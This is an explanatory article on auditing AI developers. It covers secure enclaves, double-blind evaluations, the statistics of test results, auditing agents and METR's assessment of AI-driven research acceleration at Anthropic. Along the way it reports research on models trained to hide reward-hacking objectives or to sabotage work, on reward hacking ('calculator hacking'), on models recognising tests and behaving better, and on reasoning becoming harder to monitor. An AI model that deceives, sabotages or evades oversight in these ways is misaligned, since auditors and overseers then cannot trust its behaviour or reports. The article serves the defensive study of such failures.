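A company can let auditors read documents and examine models in a secure room on its premises. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of them from about 80 countries, according to Casper and colleagues. AI developers could offer this access now, and the Illinois law expressly allows them to keep audit materials on their premises. But a company may be able to watch which files the auditors open and which tests they run, and use that to prepare for the next audit.

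Auditors can also already limit who sees confidential information by splitting their team. When two companies discuss a merger, a "clean team" may study confidential information and keep it from colleagues who make commercial decisions. Similarly, two members of an audit team could read how a developer trained its model and tell their colleagues only whether this contradicted the company's claims. The rest of the team would have to trust these two, so it would be wise to choose people who can check each other's work.

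In principle, an auditor can examine a model's internals remotely, by sending tests to the developer's servers and receiving the results without holding the weights. Some developers already let customers train models this way. But certain results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and Casper and colleagues say that designing a system that is flexible, thorough and secure is an open research problem.

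### Secure computing

All these arrangements protect the company's secrets better than the auditor's. If a developer sees the test questions, the questions may end up in its training data and make later scores unreliable. A secure enclave can protect both sides' secrets. It is a sealed environment on a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it.

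*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two sides can trust an enclave. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the software, and it changes if anyone alters the software. The developer and the auditor each compare it with the fingerprint of the software they agreed to use. If the two match, the developer sends in the model and the auditor sends in the questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

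Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a commercial model in August 2026. The evaluators were Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the Gemini model's weights and Google could not see their questions. AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute had used only public material, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that built the software.

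The pilot shows that the method works for a small commercial model and, according to Trask and colleagues, adds less than 5% to the computing required. But it still required trusting Google. An enclave should be secure unless the cloud provider and the chip maker conspire, but here Google was both the cloud provider and the developer, and its own services verified the fingerprint. Some of Google's code also remained closed to inspection because rewriting it would have taken too much work, and AVERI knowingly accepted this.

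Enclaves can also have ordinary software flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a security review of a WhatsApp system that relies on enclaves. The reviewers found 28 problems, eight of them severe. In one, the system loaded some settings after the chip had taken the fingerprint, so an insider could have added harmful code without changing the fingerprint.

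The pilot ran on one graphics chip, but the largest models need many machines. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts the links between several chips, which solves part of this problem. Trask and colleagues have not yet extended their method to large clusters. They say legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than the hardware does.

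### Proving which model the auditor tested

A developer could give the auditor a safer model than the one it gives the public. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that this is hard to detect from outputs alone because a dishonest provider can recognise test questions or mix answers from two models. If the provider swaps the model for 2% of requests, an auditor who sends 100 can expect only about two answers from the substitute.

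*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a statistical test for such swaps. The test has to allow for harmless differences, because an honest company may run the same model with different settings. It also requires the auditor to run the genuine model separately, which is easy only if the weights are public.

Cryptography could provide stronger evidence. If a company ran both the auditor's test and its public service in enclaves, the auditor could compare signed fingerprints of the weights to check that both used the same model. Google's pilot covered only the test. A zero-knowledge proof would let a company prove that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient at large computations before companies can rely on them at scale.

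For now, an auditor of a secret model can work on the company's premises, comparing fingerprints of the tested and released files and checking them against the release records. This should catch an accidental mix-up, but a company that wanted to cheat could show the auditor the wrong files.

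## Testing whether a model behaves as its developer claims

An auditor who knows they have the right model can test the developer's claims about it. Suppose the developer of the assistant that manages email and files claims that it never deletes anything without asking. The auditor runs 3,000 tasks and sees no unapproved deletions. This supports the claim, but if people use the assistant a billion times a day, it could still delete something without approval a million times a day.

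### From a claim to a set of tests

The auditor first restates the claim so that a test could contradict it. Tests cannot confirm that a model never does something, so the restated claim gives a rate, and it names the model, its settings and the kind of use. An example is "In ordinary use, version 3.2 with default settings deletes a file without approval in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks."

The auditor then defines what counts as a failure. If a user writes "tidy up this folder" and the assistant moves old drafts to the bin, reasonable people could disagree about whether the user approved that. As with the threshold, the auditor should decide how to score such cases before seeing any results.

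Next, the auditor needs situations that resemble real use. Test writers tend to produce short, tidy requests or deliberately difficult ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used real conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release, then measured the actual rate in the same way once it was released.

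The forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour across three releases were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour for which OpenAI also had a set of difficult test prompts, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the latest of the three models, it was no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. It did better on the rates that changed most, which are the ones that matter most to an auditor.

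The researchers' worst forecast was for a form of cheating they call "calculator hacking". They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that responded differently. An auditor of the file assistant would therefore have to build mailboxes and folders that behave like real ones. OpenAI's sample would not help much with this, because it excluded conversations with attached files, as well as business customers and users who had not agreed to share their data.

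Outside auditors often cannot access a company's conversations. Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats, and got weaker but still informative forecasts.

### Grading the results

A person who spent a minute on each of 3,000 transcripts would need 50 hours, so auditors often have another model grade them. The grader needs instructions as exact as the definition of failure. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) includes a sample set of instructions for the grader. Under these, the grader should judge only what the model does, and not mark it down because the situation is alarming or implausible. If in doubt, the grader should assume the situation is real.

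False alarms are easy to correct, because a person can reread every transcript that the grader flags. Missed failures are harder to find among thousands of passes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) had one model grade answers to easy questions and a rival company's model recheck the answers marked wrong. The second model judged that about 3% of them might have been right. This was a sensible check for an exam, but it could not detect wrong answers that had been marked right. In a safety audit, that kind of error is more worrying than a false alarm, because bad behaviour would go unnoticed.

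An auditor can estimate how many failures the grader misses by adding known failures to the material it grades. If the grader catches 80 of 100, the auditor can assume it misses about a fifth of real failures and raise the estimated failure rate accordingly. This works only if the planted failures are as hard to spot as real ones. Using a grader from another company also helps, since a developer's own model may share the blind spots of the model it is grading.

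### What a clean result proves

Suppose all 3,000 tests are clean and the grader is perfect. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3,000. The auditor looks for the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

If a model shows no failures in 3,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this shortcut the "rule of three" because the bound after n trials without a failure is about 3/n when n is large. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 trials cannot show that.

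| Claimed maximum failure rate | Clean trials needed | Failures a day the claim allows, at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10 million |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 1 million |
| 0.003% | About 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 1,000 |

A developer that claims one failure in a million uses needs about 3 million trials without a failure to support the claim. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million. The Frontier Model Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common errors that reviewers find in safety arguments. The table shows how low a failure rate a developer can claim from a given number of trials.

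The same arithmetic limits what an auditor can learn by rereading passes. If a person rereads 300 of them and finds no missed failure, up to 1% of the passes could still be failures, which is ten times the rate the developer claims. Planting known failures is usually a better use of the time.

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but repeating a question does not produce an independent trial. Kelly and colleagues put 544 questions to each model six times, for 3,264 tries per model. Roughly half of the unreliability they measured came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. If a model had made no mistakes, the rule would give an upper bound on its error rate of 0.09% based on tries, but 0.55% based on questions. The second bound is safer but may still be too low, because the questions come in groups of four close variants.

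After the developer corrects a failure, the auditor needs to test the model on a new sample. If the auditor reruns the same 3,000 tests, a clean result shows only that the model now passes those tests.

Even 3 million clean trials are evidence only about the kinds of situations the auditor tested. Suppose every test is a short request, but a fifth of real use consists of long sessions, in which the assistant loses track of what the user has approved and wrongly deletes something 2% of the time. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.4% (0.2 × 2%), which is four times the supposed upper bound and amounts to 4 million failures a day. Running more short tests would make the auditor more confident without correcting the error. The auditor needs a large enough separate sample of long sessions, just as for tasks in different languages.

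Criminals keep trying until something works, so a low failure rate in ordinary use is weak evidence that a model will withstand deliberate misuse. *ANCHOR* (2026), which presents a method for testing AI agents against malicious users, argues that existing automated auditors underestimate catastrophic risk because they either refuse to play malicious users or fail to get harmful results. An auditor should report results for ordinary use and deliberate misuse separately.

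### Searching for failures nobody listed

So far the auditor has looked only for failures that someone thought of in advance. To find others, auditors can read ordinary transcripts for anything odd, or have an AI agent read many more of them. Williams and colleagues found in hindsight that searching their simulated conversations this way would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

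An auditor has to check many replies to find rare misbehaviour. At the rate of calculator hacking later seen in GPT-5.4, about 0.035%, an auditor who checked 3,000 replies would have a 35% chance of finding no cases (0.999648^3,000 ≈ 0.35). OpenAI's researchers set their detection threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%.

Agents can also invent situations that a random sample would rarely contain. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and looks for anything concerning. It found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to review. Its findings can't be used to estimate how common a behaviour is, because the situations are deliberately unusual. Once the agent finds a new failure, the auditor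 should define it and measure how often it occurs in a realistic sample.

### Testing the auditors

When an auditor finds nothing, either the model is fine or the auditor missed something. Researchers can measure how often auditors miss things by planting a problem in a model and asking people who don't know what the problem is to look for it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and to conceal it. The objective was a form of "reward hacking", which means earning high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective.

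Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and none can play again because they now know the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the same game to an AI agent, which can repeat it many times, starting fresh each time. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which are tools for examining a model's internal workings. It succeeded in only 13% of attempts, partly because it often fixated on its first idea. When another process pooled the findings of many agents, the success rate rose to 42%.

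Access made a large difference in this game, where winning depended on the interpretability tools and the search of the training data. But the researchers had also used the game to develop the agent, so the agent's score may overstate its ability.

Sheshadri and colleagues used more varied targets in AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours. They trained models to have each of 14 behaviours, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and combined each kind of training data with two methods of training the model not to confess. An agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. Black-box tools did best overall, as the previous section described, but how a model had been trained affected the success rate at least as much as the tools did. Average success was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest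 group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The agent also failed to follow up on some good clues. When it investigated a model that cheated to make its code pass tests, an interpretability tool picked up signs of programming-contest problems inside the model, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a newer one might do better. Real hidden aims might be harder to find than planted ones, which tend to leave clear traces in a model.

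At these success rates, an audit that finds nothing lowers the chance that a model has a hidden aim but does not show that the model is safe. Suppose people put that chance at 10% before the audit, and the auditor never reports a hidden aim that isn't there. If the auditor would find a real one 58% of the time, the success rate of the best AuditBench tool, the chance falls to about 4.5% (0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9)). If the auditor would find it only 22% of the time, the chance falls to about 8%.

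AuditBench cannot show how often an auditor reports hidden behavior in a model that has none, because all 56 of its models have some. Another Anthropic experiment included harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly.

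The agent's scores and summaries exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but averaging across thousands of them hid the evidence, because even the harmless models misbehaved in various unrelated ways. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. This strongly supports having a person read the most extreme transcripts as well as the averages. It is weaker evidence about models that conceal their aims, because nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide. The researcher was also one of the paper's authors, and an outside team might need more than two hours.

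### Tests that measure something else

A test can be scored accurately and still not measure what its name suggests. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a test of knowledge about dangerous germs, which might measure the ability to make a biological weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. Hacking exercises may measure skill at puzzles more than skill at real attacks.

The file assistant could also pass its test simply because it couldn't work out how to open the folders, and so deleted nothing. The auditor should therefore count how many tasks the assistant completed and calculate the failure rate from those in which it could have deleted something. If there were only 600 such tasks out of 3,000, and it deleted nothing in them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.5%.

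Researchers can check a test by running it on one model with a known behaviour and another without it, and seeing whether the scores differ. Anthropic did this with tests that an AI agent had written, and the tests distinguished the two models in 88% of runs. They failed mainly on subtle or rare behaviours, which are also the ones an auditor is most likely to need help with. For dangerous abilities such as weapon-making, nobody should create the real outcome to check the test against, so auditors have to rely more on experts' judgement of what the test measures.

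### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave better during the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. The models scored between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

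These scores measure what models can do when asked directly, not whether they notice a test unprompted and act on it. The real transcripts came from public sources and may not match any one company's traffic. The scores also depended on which model wrote the replies in the transcripts, so small differences between models mean little.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments in which researchers inserted or removed a model's own remarks about being tested. This changed how often the model acted covertly in one experiment, but had at most a small effect on the answers in another, which used models with public weights. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, varied whom a model believed it was talking to. The average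 effects were small, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned this in their reasoning, but newer ones do not.

The most practical response is to test on material that doesn't look like a test. In OpenAI's simulations, models seemed to suspect a test about as rarely as they did in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, also wants auditors to sample models' behavior when the models don't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random sampling doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. OpenAI's discovery of calculator hacking in old conversations partly answers this objection, but auditors still need invented situations to test for things that only future models will be able to do, because past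 conversations contain no examples of them.

Auditors with access to a model's internals have another way to handle a model that behaves differently in tests. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a model to do this, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. It is less clear how well the method would work on a model that had learned the behavior without being deliberately trained to.

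If neither response is possible, the auditor can decline to draw a conclusion. The same paper notes that one outside evaluator did so after a model appeared to recognise its alignment tests. This was the right decision, and other evaluators should be willing to make it. In less extreme cases, Li and colleagues recommend publishing a test's recognition score next to its safety result, so that readers can discount results from tests that models easily identify.

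### Reasoning that reveals less

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors read it for signs of deception or a misunderstood task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that this evidence is getting weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people monitor AI are declining, and the accompanying technical paper adds that some are declining faster than the researchers expected. For example, models can now solve harder problems without writing down their working, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

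An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in a model's written reasoning should therefore be less reassured than a year ago. The auditor can measure how much the audit's conclusion depends on that reasoning by having graders assess the same transcripts with and without it. If the graders catch far fewer known failures without it, the audit report should say that the conclusion may not hold for a model that writes down less of its reasoning.

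The best reply is that auditors have other evidence, including what the model does, its internals and the system's logs. AISI itself still considers monitoring useful. In May 2026, Jordan Taylor, who works on oversight there, said that in Taylor's personal view people can usually catch current AIs that deliberately do bad things and find hidden goals that a model knows it has. But Taylor added that researchers may be "playing on easy-mode today", and the institute's December findings suggest that the task will get harder.

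### Averages that hide unreliable performance

A model can have a high average score and still be unreliable. Kelly and colleagues wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. For each of 18 models, they calculated how often it would answer a question correctly on a single try, and how often it would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each (16 correct answers).

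| Model | One try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than 7 points apart when scored on one try, but 29 points apart when they must succeed on all 16. Most users would notice the 29-point gap more, at least if they wanted to leave the model to work unsupervised. Part of that gap comes from Claude Opus 5.5 refusing harmless questions, which lowered its score on the 16-try measure by 4.4 points.

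The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. People also make mistakes on it. Individuals who tried one question from each group answered 90.8% correctly, even after the researchers had discarded the questions people found hardest. If a person's mistakes were independent, they would get four such questions in a row right only about 68% of the time (0.908^4). The best model is impressively consistent by that standard.

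Asking a colleague often catches a person's mistake, but having one model check another works less well because models tend to fail on the same questions. In one group of four variants, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong, while they rarely missed the other three. Two models could therefore agree on a wrong answer. For the file assistant, the auditor should repeat each task several times, report how many tasks it always gets right, and have a person look at the ones it always gets wrong.

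## Auditing AI research: project review and inspection inside companies

Testing a finished model comes too late to prevent some kinds of harm. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during one of OpenAI's own hacking tests. Audits limited to public products can also miss what happens inside a company. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what it disclosed in August 2026. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic did not run the filters meant to stop its models from helping build biological weapons on chats with its contractors. It also revealed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. An auditor who tested only the public products would have missed both.

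Researchers can also cause harm by publishing. In 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company, reported an experiment with software that designs medicines. They changed the software to favor toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and in less than six hours it generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The scientists made none of the molecules and withheld some details, but anyone who read about the method could try something similar.

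A newer worry is that AI may speed up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though more code does not necessarily mean faster progress. If models help build their successors, a fault in one model could affect the next before anyone outside the company knows that either exists.

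### Review before a project starts

Universities already review some research in advance. In the United States, most federally funded research on people needs approval from an institutional review board. This system grew out of abuses in medical experiments, and its rules protect living people whom researchers interact with or whose identifiable private information they use. Most work on AI models involves no such people, and neither did the drug-design experiment. Under the rules, boards should also not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the findings. If the scientists had interviewed chemists about the software, a board could have protected the chemists' privacy without considering the risk that the software would be used to design nerve agents.

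Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review is an attempt to fill this gap. Researchers who apply for certain grants must describe their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines comments on the statement and can ask for changes, and researchers receive the money only after completing the process. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the first year, when the panel considered 41 proposals to an AI grant programme. The panel's most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the range of people consulted, misuse, and unrepresentative data.

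All the researchers who answered a survey were willing to use the process again, and 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project, though the survey was small (95% confidence interval: 37% to 77%). The survey asked for researchers' opinions of the review and did not measure whether it prevented harm. Still, a project's design is easy to change at this stage, and a later auditor could check whether the researchers had kept their promises.

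Conferences have tried something similar at the end of a project, after the experiments are finished. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact. Authors tended to write more readily about benefits than harms. The next year, the conference replaced the statement with a checklist, which includes a question about negative effects on society. ICML, another large conference, now requires impact statements, but authors can use a stock sentence if they don't think their work's consequences need highlighting.

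The Stanford review influences researchers because they want the grant, and conferences influence them because they want to publish. Neither incentive affects a company that pays for its own research and keeps it secret. A company could create a similar incentive by refusing computing power to any large project that has not been reviewed, but outsiders would have to inspect the company to know whether it enforced that rule.

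### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed inspection of this kind so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR wanted to estimate how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the terms. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly to analyse data.

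Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a person-year, far less than a company-wide audit would take, but METR was investigating only one question and saw unusually sensitive records. METR's list of these records, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes measurements from training, the computing power used for different kinds of training, test scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. Bot Mutiny also lists figures on staffing and on the use of AI within the company.

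Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. The review was a reasonable precaution, but the episode shows how easily staff can move between auditors and developers.

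On 15 October, two weeks before the work ended, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to be accountable for decisions when it cannot publish all the evidence behind them. Six METR employees received equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings.

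### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

METR based its public estimate mainly on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic uses internally. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so researchers can compare models that were given different tests. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models against time and fitted one line to the scores from March 2024 to October 2025 and another to the scores since then. The acceleration is the slope of the second line divided by the slope of the first.

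The recent trend in METR's graph rises by about 29 points a year, according to a reader who redrew it (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). METR's main estimate is that progress accelerated by a factor of 1.9, which implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year (29 / 1.9 ≈ 15). On this estimate, Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as it would have made in nearly two years at its old pace.

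A ratio like this depends as much on the earlier period as on the recent one. If Anthropic's models had previously improved by 20 points a year, the same recent scores would give an acceleration of only 1.45. METR warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make the later increase look larger than it is.

The 95% confidence interval for the estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, the estimate ranged from 1.1, a slight acceleration, to 2.9, or almost three years of progress in one year. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

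When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the first explanation is right, the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9.

The records of unreleased models substantially affected the result. Mowshowitz notes that, with only the public models, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single leap with its Mythos model and otherwise progressed at its old pace. The newer internal models kept improving faster than the old trend, which makes a single leap much less likely. But dprkay found that a leap at Mythos followed by a more modest acceleration, to 1.63 times the old slope, also fits the data quite well. An outsider testing products could not have examined the question this way,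 because the most informative models were unreleased.

METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR relied partly on evidence it could not publish. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and not everyone on the team agreed with the judgement. Benchmarks also become less informative as models approach full marks, which is happening to the ones Anthropic uses.

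### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company can speed up its research by hiring more people, buying more chips or having better ideas. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the change. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the rate has gone from 1 to 1.9, AI would have contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase.

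The interviews suggest how this could happen. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed, so METR could not settle the question by asking them.

In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR regarded this as very loose evidence because people voted with emoji. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how staff could be 12 times faster while the company improves its models only twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

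Cotra attributes better models to two sources, more training compute and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of Anthropic's progress, or 0.5 of an old rate of 1. If the rate doubles to 2 and compute still contributes 0.5, methods must contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. If methods originally contributed two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

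Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so working faster does not produce better methods at the same rate. In a simple economic model in which labour and experimental computing matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of the amount of labour:

progress in methods ∝ √(labour × experimental computing)

The researchers would need to do four to nine times as much work to find better methods two or three times as fast with the same computing power. Cotra raises this to about ten times because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

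The similarity between 10 and 12 is not strong evidence. The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing matter equally. If labour counted for only a third, the researchers would have to do between 8 and 27 times as much work. People are also bad at estimating their own productivity, so an auditor should not treat either number as a measurement.

Anthropic's progress may instead have doubled in speed in late 2025 because the company benefited late from a training method that AI companies began using in 2024. They used large amounts of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to teach models to reason at length before answering. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed at that time while Anthropic's did not.

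METR also thinks that other factors mattered in late 2025, but it disagrees about what has kept the pace high since then. A new training method could raise the pace for years, so the lasting increase does not settle the question. Records of how many experiments researchers ran before and after they had AI help would be more useful. Readers cannot weigh the evidence for METR's answer because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

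### What readers must take on trust

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included measurements of intermediate steps, estimates of how fast methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

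Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety framework, later wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to develop AI faster.

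This argument is stronger than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets. If faster AI development is dangerous, a report that helps every developer go faster would increase the danger. But a company that only wants to stay ahead of its competitors would also hide good methods, and readers can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction.

Readers therefore have to trust that the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions, although METR concedes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. They also have to trust that Anthropic's records were complete, which METR could test only within the limits of its access, and that METR objected firmly enough to redactions it thought unjustified. METR has a reason to soften such objections, because it says that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also says that the public has to rely on its judgement "much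 more than would be ideal".

METR asked for less trust when it examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The later work dealt with the methods that give a company its lead, so it was likely to contain more secrets. Audits of research will often have this problem, because the evidence that explains how fast a company is progressing is what its rivals most want.

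Letting more people see the evidence without publishing it could reduce the problem. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should want to see the full report and could subpoena Anthropic. A second team of evaluators could examine the unredacted material and say publicly whether they agree that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. They would not need to reveal any methods, and a disagreement would be very informative.

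### METR's reviews of Anthropic's own reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's accounts of its research. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". More broadly, METR objected that the company had looked for complete automation and neglected the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate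 research before it could do all of it.

If METR had seen only the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It was reassured by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field. An auditor who judged only the conclusion would have rated the report well. METR judged the argument separately and showed that Anthropic had reached the right answer by a method that might fail with the next model.

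Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR wrote a second review that took them into account. METR published both reviews and recommended the original, which assessed what Anthropic had first written. This is good practice, because otherwise a company could correct the mistakes an auditor found and leave no trace of them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

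By August, the main issue was how much AI was speeding up research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace. METR saw a private version of the same risk report, and Brinsa compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

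Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic could defend its wording as literally true, since its best estimate was below two. But a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" will probably imagine 1.4 or 1.5, and will not suspect that the company considers two plausible.

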